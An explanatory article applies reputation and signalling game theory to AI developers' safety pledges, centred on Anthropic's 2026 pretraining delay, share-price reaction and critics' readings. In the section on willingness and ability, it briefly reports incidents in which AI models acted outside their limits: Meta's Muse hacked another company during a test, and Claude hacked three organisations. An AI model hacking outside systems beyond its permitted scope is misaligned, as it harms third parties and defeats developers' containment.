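# Reputation and signalling models of AI developers' safety commitments

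## What does it mean for an AI developer to have a reputation for safety?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly promise to test their models for safety before release, disclose what they find and, in some cases, hold a model back or stop work altogether. People outside a company usually cannot see whether it will keep such a promise once doing so becomes expensive. Economists have studied the same problem in other industries since the early 1980s, mostly with reputation models, in which outsiders use a firm's record to infer what kind of firm it is. Closely related signalling models deal with what outsiders can learn from a statement or an act that requires a sacrifice. Both belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

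In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). That condition has not arisen, so the pledge is untested. An engineer choosing between two job offers and a legislator considering whether a law is necessary still have to decide how much to trust the pledge before it is tested.

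Other promises come with dates on which an observer can check them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. But most decisions that rely on the promise to stop come before anyone could test it.

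Reading the wording of a commitment more closely doesn't help much either, since any developer can publish the same sentence. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct by the companies that make them. The observer therefore has to return to the developer's record and ask how much it can tell her.

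### Types and beliefs

Here, a pledge is a developer's public promise about its future safety conduct, and an observer is anyone who has to decide whether to trust the developer, such as a customer, recruit, investor, legislator or rival. Game theorists model the observer's uncertainty by assuming that the developer has a type, known only to the developer, that determines whether it keeps a pledge when doing so is against its interest. The simplest version has two types. A committed developer (the "commitment type" in the literature) keeps its pledge even then, while an opportunistic developer (the "normal" type) keeps its pledge only when doing so benefits it.

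These labels describe a developer's conduct, not its character. In the models, a committed developer does the same thing every time, whether out of conviction or because it has a charter that is hard to change. An opportunistic developer may have respectable reasons for what it does. RogerDearnaley, commenting on LessWrong under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argued that a company would make a bad bet by stopping alone if it sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome from building advanced AI quickly itself, and only a 60% chance if a rival does. Such a company might in good faith drop a pledge to stop, but it would still count as opportunistic because its conduct depends on the payoff.

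In these models, a developer's reputation is the probability that observers assign to it being committed. A reputation of 20% means that observers think there is a one-in-five chance that the developer will keep its pledge no matter how much it loses by doing so.

The word "reputation" also has a looser use, which Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish from this one in their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly may each behave well because any lapse would end the cooperation. People often say that such parties are "maintaining a reputation", but neither is learning anything about the other. Mailath and Samuelson point out that, in the standard theory of repeated games, a firm's record of good behaviour gives customers no reason to think good behaviour is more likely now than on the first day. The models need types because past behaviour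 is informative about future behaviour only when customers are uncertain about the firm's type.

### Who lasts and who moves on

Standard reputation models have one long-lived player, here the developer, and a series of short-lived ones. The developer faces the same situation once per model generation, and what it does now affects how observers treat it later. Its discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next period relative to this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a developer values a dollar of profit one generation away at 90 cents, two generations away at 81 cents, and seven generations away at less than 50 cents. A shortage of cash lowers the discount factor. A belief that two or three more generations will settle the whole contest presumably lowers it too, however rich the company is.

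A short-lived observer looks at the public record, makes the one choice that suits her now and leaves the game. A recruit choosing between offers and a small customer signing a year's contract both come fairly close to this. In his account of his own company's appeal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once a few candidates had told them so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite the practice to fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruiting.

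Regulators and large investors don't fit the description of a short-lived observer well. The White House officials who met the six companies expect to deal with them again when the deadlines arrive, and a pension fund may hold Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, for decades. Mailath and Samuelson report that reputation results weaken when the observer is also long-lived. This is because a short-lived observer who is convinced that the developer will behave well in this round makes her best response to that, while a long-lived one also has to consider how her response will affect later rounds.

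In their numerical example, the observer is certain that the other player will act well in this round. She can answer in a way that suits them both and earns her 10, or in a way that hurts the other player and earns her 9. But there is a 10% chance that the other player is of a type that wants her to alternate between the two answers, and will punish any departure by holding her to at most 1 per round from then on. Alternating earns her about 9.5 per round on average, while departing earns at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. She therefore alternates, and the other player is hurt in every second round despite acting well. Similarly, a regulator might be sure that a developer will keep its pledge this year but still refuse to relax inspections, because it fears what the developer would do next year if inspections were relaxed. The models therefore apply most directly to customers and recruits,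 and less reliably to governments.

### The game played once

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) introduces its results with a small game, and Mailath and Samuelson's survey uses the same numbers for a firm that chooses how much effort to put into its product. Neither work is about AI. The table below applies the game to a developer and an observer. In each generation, the developer keeps or breaks its pledge, and the observer decides whether to trust it without seeing which it did. Trusting the developer might mean taking a job there, signing a contract with it or not drafting a bill. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the observer's.

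| | Observer trusts | Observer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps its pledge** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer breaks its pledge** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the observer trusts the developer, the developer earns 3 by breaking the pledge and 2 by keeping it. If she does not, it earns 1 by breaking the pledge and 0 by keeping it. The developer earns 1 more by breaking the pledge in either case, so an opportunistic developer that plays only once will break it.

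The observer's choice depends on the probability *m* that she assigns to the developer keeping its pledge. If she trusts the developer, she earns 3 with probability *m* and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3*m*. If she does not, she earns 2 with probability *m* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + *m*. Trusting is better when 3*m* is greater than 1 + *m*, which means she must think the developer is more than 50% likely to keep its pledge.

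Now suppose she knows that the developer is opportunistic. She can work out from the payoffs that it will break its pledge, so she withholds her trust, and each side gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the top left cell, where the developer gets 2 and the observer gets 3. A promise does not get them there because it does not change the payoffs.

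The developer has no way to bind itself to keep the pledge. If it could, and observers believed it, they would trust it and it would earn 2. This is the commitment payoff, and the gap between 2 and 1 is what a good reputation might be worth to an opportunistic developer in each generation. Less comfortably, the same table implies that the developer would do best to bind itself to keep its pledges only just often enough to be trusted. If it bound itself to keep them two times in three, it would still have the observer's trust and would average 2⅓. Just above one time in two, it would average almost 2.5.

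The payoffs are illustrative, and the least realistic assumption for this industry is the fixed gain of 1 from breaking a pledge. How much a developer gives up by keeping a pledge depends on how close its rivals are. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; the same delay would matter little to a company two years ahead. The reward for being trustworthy is also hard to measure. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay, but the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The share price therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from investors rewarding the pledge.

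### Learning from the record

Let the game repeat, with observers unsure of the type, and each generation's conduct becomes evidence. Observers in the models revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation of a piece of evidence by how well it predicted that evidence:

new reputation = (*r* × *c*) / (*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *o*)

Here *r* is the old reputation, *c* is the chance of seeing this evidence if the developer is committed, and *o* is the chance of seeing it if the developer is opportunistic.

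Suppose a developer starts with a reputation of 20%, meaning observers think there is a 20% chance that it is committed rather than opportunistic. After each generation, they learn about its conduct from an outside safety report. A developer that kept its pledge gets a clean report 90% of the time, while one that broke it gets a clean report 30% of the time, because some breaches escape notice. Observers expect an opportunistic developer to break its pledge. The probability of a committed developer with a clean report is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and that of an opportunistic developer with a clean report is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. After one clean report, the developer's reputation rises to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%, which is still below the 50% at which observers begin to trust it. A second clean report raises it to 69%, so they trust the developer. If the first report had been bad, its reputation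 would have dropped from 20% to about 3%.

How much a clean report raises the reputation depends heavily on what observers expect of the opportunistic type. If they expect it to keep its pledge half the time, and so to get clean reports 60% of the time, the first clean report raises the reputation only to 27%. If they expect it to always keep its pledge for now, they learn nothing from a clean report, because both types are equally likely to earn one. Observers can also trust a developer to keep its pledge while believing that it is probably opportunistic. With a 20% reputation and an opportunistic type that keeps its pledge half the time, the overall chance of a kept pledge is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

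The safety report in the example is a case of imperfect monitoring because observers see only a noisy signal of the developer's conduct. Under perfect monitoring, they would see every breach, and a single breach would prove the developer opportunistic. Cripps and colleagues show that under imperfect monitoring, a reputation for conduct that is not in the developer's short-term interest cannot last forever.

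Anthropic's delay is a good example of a noisy signal, because it carries some information but falls well short of proof. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked how an outsider could tell the delay from the ordinary gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a sham. Tech Trenches, a hostile source, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the same post concedes that the company did move something, and that it had already described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

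### Willing and able

Developers can also break safety pledges they fully intended to keep. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists incidents from 2026 in which AI models acted outside their limits. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test, and Meta said that a "misconfiguration" by the testing firm had let the model reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In either case, a developer that had pledged to keep its models contained would have broken that pledge unintentionally.

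The two-type model treats a willing developer's inability to keep a pledge only as noise, in the 10% of bad reports that go to a developer of good faith. An observer should estimate it separately. If she thinks a developer is 80% likely to be willing to keep a pledge, and 60% likely to be able to if willing, the chance of a kept pledge is 48%, which is too low for her to trust the developer in this game. A better reputation for sincerity would raise the chance enough here, but a developer that is only 45% likely to be able to keep its pledge falls short even if its sincerity is certain. Unwillingness and inability also have different remedies. The prospect of losing customers can change what a developer wants to do, and may push it to spend more on security, but it does not produce a containment method that nobody has invented yet.

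An outsider who sees only the result can find it hard to tell whether a developer was unable to keep a safety pledge or broke it opportunistically. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. thezvi judges that the companies have delivered something useful but less than that, because full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning firm with trade secrets to protect. That explanation sounds like inability, but the model also predicts that an opportunistic developer will break a pledge when keeping it becomes burdensome.

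The promise to stop depends on the developer's ability to recognize when it should. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks he would realize that Anthropic could not build AI safely, if that were so. The pledge takes effect only when the company's own beliefs change, so a developer could make it sincerely and still carry on because it had missed the evidence that should have changed its mind.

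## Can a pledge or a costly act reveal what kind of developer made it?

A developer of either type can publish a pledge in an afternoon. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because it is equally easy to send whatever the sender's type. In the one-round game, being trusted adds 2 to a developer's payoff whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it. If the words "we would stop" were enough to win that trust, both types would publish them. Each type would then pledge with 100% probability, so under Bayes' rule a reputation of 20% would stay at 20%.

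Cheap talk can still carry some information when the sender's interests partly overlap with the listener's, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly. The developer also wants them to rise with the danger, but always 0.1 looser.

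The regulator can't believe an exact figure, because the developer would understate the danger, but she can believe a coarse report. If the developer reports only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, she sets restrictions at 0.85 or 0.35, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of the line do best by telling the truth. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 looser than she did, she could learn nothing from its report.

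A pledge to stop allows less of this partial honesty, because both types of developer want the observer's trust equally and differ only in what they would do with it.

Rosenstock, who has doubts about explicit commitments, suggests that observers look beyond them. She starts from a simple game in which one player sees how a coin lands and sends one of two messages to another player, who has to work out which side came up. Either message can mean heads. The meaning comes from a habit that rewards both players, and it can develop without anyone intending it. By analogy, everything a company visibly does can inform observers about its ethics, including what it leaves unsaid, and the company can't choose which parts they find informative. She would judge a signal by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. She also acknowledges that a company may be unable to afford expensive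 signals and stay competitive.

Another obstacle, according to Brundage in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, is that the evidence that would convince outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. He thinks the problem is worth solving partly because developers find it easier to be careful when they know their rivals are being careful too.

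### Paying to be believed

The standard answer to cheap talk comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't tell which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree. The degree can identify the productive applicants even if it taught them nothing, provided that studying is harder for the others. An act that is equally hard for both types can't distinguish between them.

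For an AI developer, the equivalent of the degree might be a delay. Let *B* be what being believed is worth to a developer of either type, and let *k* be the number of weeks by which it postpones its next model. Each week costs a committed developer *a* and an opportunistic one *b*. A committed developer has to keep its pledge, but it can choose whether to delay as well, and it makes that choice by comparing costs and benefits like anyone else. Observers who treat a delay of *k* weeks as proof of commitment will be right if

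*a* × *k* ≤ *B* ≤ *b* × *k*

The left half of the condition means that the delay is worthwhile for a committed developer, and the right half means that an opportunistic developer would lose more than it gained by copying the delay.

Suppose that trust lasts for one model generation, so that *B* is 2, and that each week of delay lowers a committed developer's payoff by 0.2 and an opportunistic one's by 0.5. Any delay between 4 and 10 weeks then separates the types. With a six-week delay, the committed developer loses 1.2 to gain 2. The opportunistic developer would lose 3 for the same gain, so it keeps training. Observers who initially put the probability that a developer is committed at 20% raise it to 100% if the developer delays and lower it to zero if it doesn't. A four-week delay would have separated the types just as well, so the extra two weeks have no signalling value.

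If trust lasts for two generations and the discount factor is 0.9, *B* rises to 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. The opportunistic developer still loses 3 by delaying six weeks, so the delay is now worthwhile. If it always delayed, the types would pool, and observers would learn nothing from the delay. They would still put the developer's reputation at 20%, which is too low for them to trust it, so delaying would bring no reward.

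In one stable, intermediate outcome, the opportunistic developer delays one time in four, so a delay raises the developer's reputation to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%. At that reputation, an observer who expects an opportunistic developer to break its pledge is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. She trusts about 79% of the time, just enough for the opportunistic developer to break even by delaying. The committed developer can instead restore full separation by waiting longer, for at least 7.6 weeks. A developer has to give up more to prove that it deserves a reputation for safety when that reputation is more valuable.

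### Why would a week cost one type more?

None of this works unless *b* is larger than *a*, which isn't obvious. One reason to expect it is that a committed developer needs time anyway for security and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) to keep its pledge, so a delay mostly brings forward work it would have done later. An opportunistic developer would have skipped some of that work, so it gets less in return for the lost time. A committed developer may also employ people who would leave if it rushed.

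There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The model assumes that the two types of developer are alike in everything else, but a rich opportunistic developer can outlast a poor committed one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its cash on hand at $131 billion, which would pay for a long delay whether the company was committed or opportunistic. An opportunistic developer could also schedule its delay for a week when it had little to do, such as between training runs. In that case *b* would be close to zero and the delay would be cheap talk.

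### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines cost more broadly than Spence does. It counts any statement or act as costly if the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down, and it describes four ways of creating that potential loss.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI |
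|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | On breaking a public commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Test facilities, licensing and registration requirements |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

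Tied hands change a developer's incentive to break its pledge, but sunk costs don't. If breaking the pledge costs more than 1 in lost business or legal penalties, even an opportunistic developer does better by keeping it, so an observer can trust the pledge without knowing the developer's type. After a sunk cost such as a six-week delay, an opportunistic developer still earns 3 by breaking its pledge and 2 by keeping it. The delay helps the observer only if an opportunistic developer would have refused to make it. I would also put many public testing commitments closer to cheap talk than CSET's first row implies, since they tie a developer's hands only if someone else penalises it for breaking them.

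One of CSET's case studies covers companies' signals around the release of large language models, and the best-known example is the first Claude. In a 2024 profile, TIME reported that Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing its safety internally instead of releasing it because he wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one about three months later by launching ChatGPT. According to TIME, Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

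Those billions exaggerate the strength of the signal, which depends on the cost a developer expects when it makes the decision. Few people in the summer of 2022 foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. But Anthropic can't have expected much public credit for withholding a product that hardly anyone had heard of, so even a modest sacrifice would have put off an opportunistic developer. The decision may still have a more mundane explanation, such as a small company concluding that its product wasn't ready. Amodei told TIME that he suspected it was the right decision but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

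A later and much shorter delay shows that the sacrifice involved in waiting depends on timing as well as length. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that the nearly finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but it came at a bad time for an impatient company. Anthropic's written policy also provided for this kind of step, so the company may have been following a rule as much as acting on a preference.

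### The six-week delay of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down, which in itself required little of Anthropic. The sequel reported that Anthropic had acted, by delaying pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) of its next model. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei says the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and that no safety incident prompted the move.

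According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others. It was trying out a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which staff may not use the model for research on more capable successors. In CSET's terms, the six-week delay is a sunk cost and the 14-day waits are instalment costs. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end the waits whenever it likes.

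Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, but an outside estimate in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* is that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He considers the 14-day wait more important. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

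Lifland is estimating the delay's benefit to the public, not its cost to Anthropic. Releasing a model six weeks late could lose the company a lot of sales while barely slowing its research. Still, research continued during the delay, which keeps his estimate low and also means that a developer of either type gives up less by delaying.

The stated purpose of the delay weakens it further as a signal. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, described a delay, apparently the same one, as a way to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the product, so a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect them. The alignment work is somewhat better evidence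 of Anthropic's type, although a model that behaves as intended is also easier to sell.

I think the staff transfers are better evidence than the six-week delay. RogerDearnaley, the commenter who defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally, counts them among several costly actions that were missing from the headlines. When researchers leave capabilities work, the next model goes without their work every week, whereas a training run that starts late may catch up. However, outsiders have to take the company's word for the number of transfers.

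Investors and the public also got rather different messages. thezvi interprets the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and as telling investors that pacing, apart from admitting outside evaluators, had to apply to the whole industry. Five weeks later, Amodei described steps the company had taken alone. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a prospectus has to list risks and an essay doesn't, but they would lead to different estimates of *a* and *b*.

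Amodei's essay also claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The biggest recent example is Mythos, a model the company held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches finds it odd that this four-month delay got only a defensive post on X months later, while the six-week delay in November came with a legislative programme and a news cycle. The longer delay is probably stronger evidence of the company's type, though it drew much less praise. thezvi judges the overall record to be mixed because Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases circumstances left it no choice.

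### What did the share price reward?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, or $14.57 each, on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reports that the company was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares briefly passed $115, so the rise comes to about $250 billion. A costly signal can work even when the reward is quick. Spence's graduates get higher salaries as soon as employers see the degree, which still works as a signal because unproductive people would have found it too hard to earn. The problem with the delay is the size of the reward. If the delay accounted for even a tenth of the rise, the reward would be about $25 billion, more than the company's revenue for the whole third quarter, which thezvi gives as $16.8 billion. An opportunistic developer that expected that much for waiting six weeks would also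 wait.

But the rise could have many other causes. Besides the index funds that had to buy the stock that day, CFi.CN lists new "buy" ratings from several investment banks and bargain hunting after the price had fallen below its $83 IPO price. It also mentions that the safety measures eased some investors' worries. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had already gained roughly 11% on the previous Friday, before anyone had read the essay. A 15.9% jump is also less remarkable in a stock this volatile, which *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) traces from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a close of $121.04 on 3 December.

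Even the part of the rise that came from the essay may not have been a reward for caution. According to Mynavi News, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. An investor could have bought Anthropic shares because of the software news without caring about the delay. If the delay was the one in the prospectus, it had already been public for five weeks.

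A cleaner test of how investors value safety would need a delay announced on an otherwise ordinary day by a company whose shares had traded for years.

We can infer something about motive from the order of events. Anthropic chose the delay before it had any publicly traded shares, and warned in its prospectus that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. The November jump can't have been the reason for the delay, although a company about to list might have hoped for a warm reception. The next developer to consider a delay will have seen the jump, and may well misjudge what caused it. That developer's expected *B* is higher, so observers should find its delay less convincing.

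### How critics and rivals read it

People drew opposite conclusions about the sender from the same announcement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected that Amodei's proposed rules would let established laboratories with armies of lawyers close the market behind them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, even an opportunistic incumbent would have reason to make a show of restraint, because it would help pass a law that hurts smaller competitors more. Congressman Greg Casar wanted to go further than Amodei. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

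People disagreed about Anthropic's sincerity before the delay. In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Under Bayes' rule, both men can go on disagreeing after a costly act. Someone who thinks an opportunistic Anthropic would also have delayed, to get its law passed, has no reason to change his view of its sincerity when it delays.

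Rivals had a chance to match the delay. Tech Trenches reports that on the same day OpenAI published a statement, signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other laboratories to commit to the same. The statement gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so it is a clear case of cheap talk, even if its signatories believe it. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

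As rivals copy each other's responsible practices, in what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", those practices become less informative as signals of commitment. Once every developer delays its models or admits outside evaluators to attract recruits, an observer can no longer use either practice to identify the committed ones. The public could still be better off, since it benefits from a careful test even if the company ran it to improve its image.

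Afterimage, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, argued that Amodei would not fake a pause unless AI far beyond human ability was only months away, since doing so now would throw away trust "for very minor gains". This is a reason to believe the delay was real, but an opportunistic developer might also have really delayed for the same reason, as long as the trust was worth more to it than the weeks it lost.

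## Why would an opportunistic developer keep its pledges at first?

The value of that trust depends on how often the developer will need it again. An opportunistic developer that expects to release ten more models can benefit from being trusted ten more times, so it may keep an expensive pledge today to protect those benefits. Game theorists had trouble modelling this. A developer that knows which model will be its last also knows that it will have no reason to keep its pledge then, and this undermines the earlier pledges too.

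### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) with a chain that has a shop in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or fight by cutting its prices. Fighting costs the chain more than sharing, but it leaves the competitor worse off than if it had stayed out. We would expect the chain to fight the first few competitors at a loss to deter the rest.

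Selten showed that the chain can't deter competitors by fighting earlier ones if everyone knows the payoffs and reasons correctly. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. The competitor there can predict this and enters, whatever the chain did before. Fighting in the second-last town therefore achieves nothing, so the chain shares that market as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the next competitor would expect the chain to share even after watching it fight every previous one.

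The same reasoning applies to the game between a developer and its observers. If everyone knows that the developer is opportunistic and that ten generations remain, it will break its pledge in the tenth. Keeping the pledge in the ninth can't change that, so it breaks the pledge then too, and so on back to the first. Observers never trust it, and it earns 1 per generation, or 10 in total. Selten called his result a paradox because he didn't expect well-informed people to behave like this, and he looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning.

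### A small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that perfectly rational players would also behave as common sense suggests if they were slightly unsure about one another. In their version, competitors think the chain might enjoy fighting. In the paper's main example, even if they put the chance of this at only one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. An ordinary chain would also fight any competitor that entered at that stage, because sharing the market would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting.

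Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion, but in their model competitors suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They suggest several reasons for this suspicion. For example, the chain may have bound itself in advance, or its decisions may come from a group whose preferences don't add up to a single goal. The second reason seems plausible for an AI developer whose founders, safety staff and investors want different things.

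Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the chain could still have a reputation to protect if every competitor knew it disliked fighting but didn't know whether the others knew. Similarly, a developer could have reason to keep its pledges even if every observer privately thought it opportunistic, as long as they were unsure what the others thought.

### Working back from the last generation

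Neither paper is about AI, but their method applies to the running game. Suppose that the game lasts a known number of generations, observers see every breach, and the discount factor is 1, so future payoffs count in full. After a single breach, Selten's argument applies, and the developer earns 1 in each remaining generation.

In the last generation, an opportunistic developer breaks its pledge. Observers therefore trust the developer only if its reputation is at least 50%.

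In the second-last generation, keeping the pledge lowers the developer's payoff by 1, while being trusted in the last generation raises it by 2. If its reputation is already above 50%, an opportunistic developer keeps the pledge and is trusted in the last generation. Below 50%, the only stable outcome is for it to keep the pledge with the probability at which doing so raises its reputation to exactly 50%. If observers expected it to always keep the pledge, they would learn nothing when it did and would not trust it next time, so it would have no reason to keep it. If they expected it to always break the pledge, keeping it would raise its reputation to 100%, so it would do better by keeping it.

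By Bayes' rule, keeping a pledge changes the developer's reputation from *r* to *r* divided by the overall chance that it would keep the pledge. For the new reputation to be 50%, that chance must be 2*r*. Observers trust the developer if the chance is at least 50%, so with two generations left, a reputation of 25% is enough.

With three generations left, the developer's reputation needs to reach 25% next time instead of 50%. The overall chance of a kept pledge is then 4*r*, so observers trust the developer if its reputation is at least 12.5%. Each additional generation halves this threshold, so with *n* generations left it is (½)ⁿ. An opportunistic developer is certain to keep its pledge as long as its reputation is above the level it will need next time, (½)ⁿ⁻¹.

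Suppose a developer has a reputation of 10%. With five generations left, it will need only 6.25% next time, so it keeps its pledge for certain, as it does at every earlier stage. With four left, it will need 12.5%, which is more than it has, and the overall chance of a kept pledge falls to 0.1 / 0.125 = 80%. Committed developers account for 10 percentage points of this, and opportunistic ones for the other 70. Since the developer is opportunistic in 90% of cases, an opportunistic developer keeps its pledge 70 / 90 = 78% of the time.

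| Generations left, including this one | Reputation if the developer has never broken a pledge | How often observers trust it | Chance that an opportunistic developer breaks its pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Always | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | Always | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | Half the time | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | Half the time | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | Half the time | 100% |

Observers trust the developer half the time in each of the last three generations because this makes an opportunistic developer indifferent between keeping and breaking its pledge in the generation before. Keeping the pledge means giving up 1 for a half chance of gaining 2, so the expected gain equals the loss. Eight in nine opportunistic developers break a pledge before the last generation, and the rest do so in the last.

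Over ten generations, an opportunistic developer earns 18 on average, instead of the 10 it would earn if everyone knew its type. A committed developer earns 17, because it keeps its pledge even in the last generation.

In the first six generations, both types keep their pledges. Observers are therefore right to trust the developer, but they learn nothing about its type, so its reputation is still 10% after six kept pledges.

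These results depend heavily on what observers suspect. Kreps and Wilson admit that a reputation is unusually easy to destroy in their model, and that this is partly why it is worth protecting. They also think a theorist could probably produce almost any behaviour in a long game by choosing the observers' initial doubts cleverly enough, and that game theory gives no guidance on which doubts to choose. For instance, five kept pledges would reassure observers much less if they suspected the developer of being a type that keeps its first five pledges and breaks the sixth.

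### When nobody knows which generation is the last

AI developers don't know how many model generations remain. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) analyses games that likewise have no known last period, and in which the long-lived player discounts the future. Repetition alone allows good outcomes in these games but doesn't guarantee them. Mailath and Samuelson note that in the running game, a patient firm of known type could end up with any average payoff between 1 and 2. At a payoff of 1, observers never trust the developer and it never keeps a pledge.

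A small chance that the developer is committed rules out the worst of these outcomes if the developer is patient enough. Suppose an opportunistic developer keeps every pledge. Observers refuse to trust it only when they think it at most 50% likely to keep its current pledge. When it then keeps the pledge, its reputation is divided by that probability and so at least doubles. In generations when observers do trust it, keeping the pledge never lowers its reputation.

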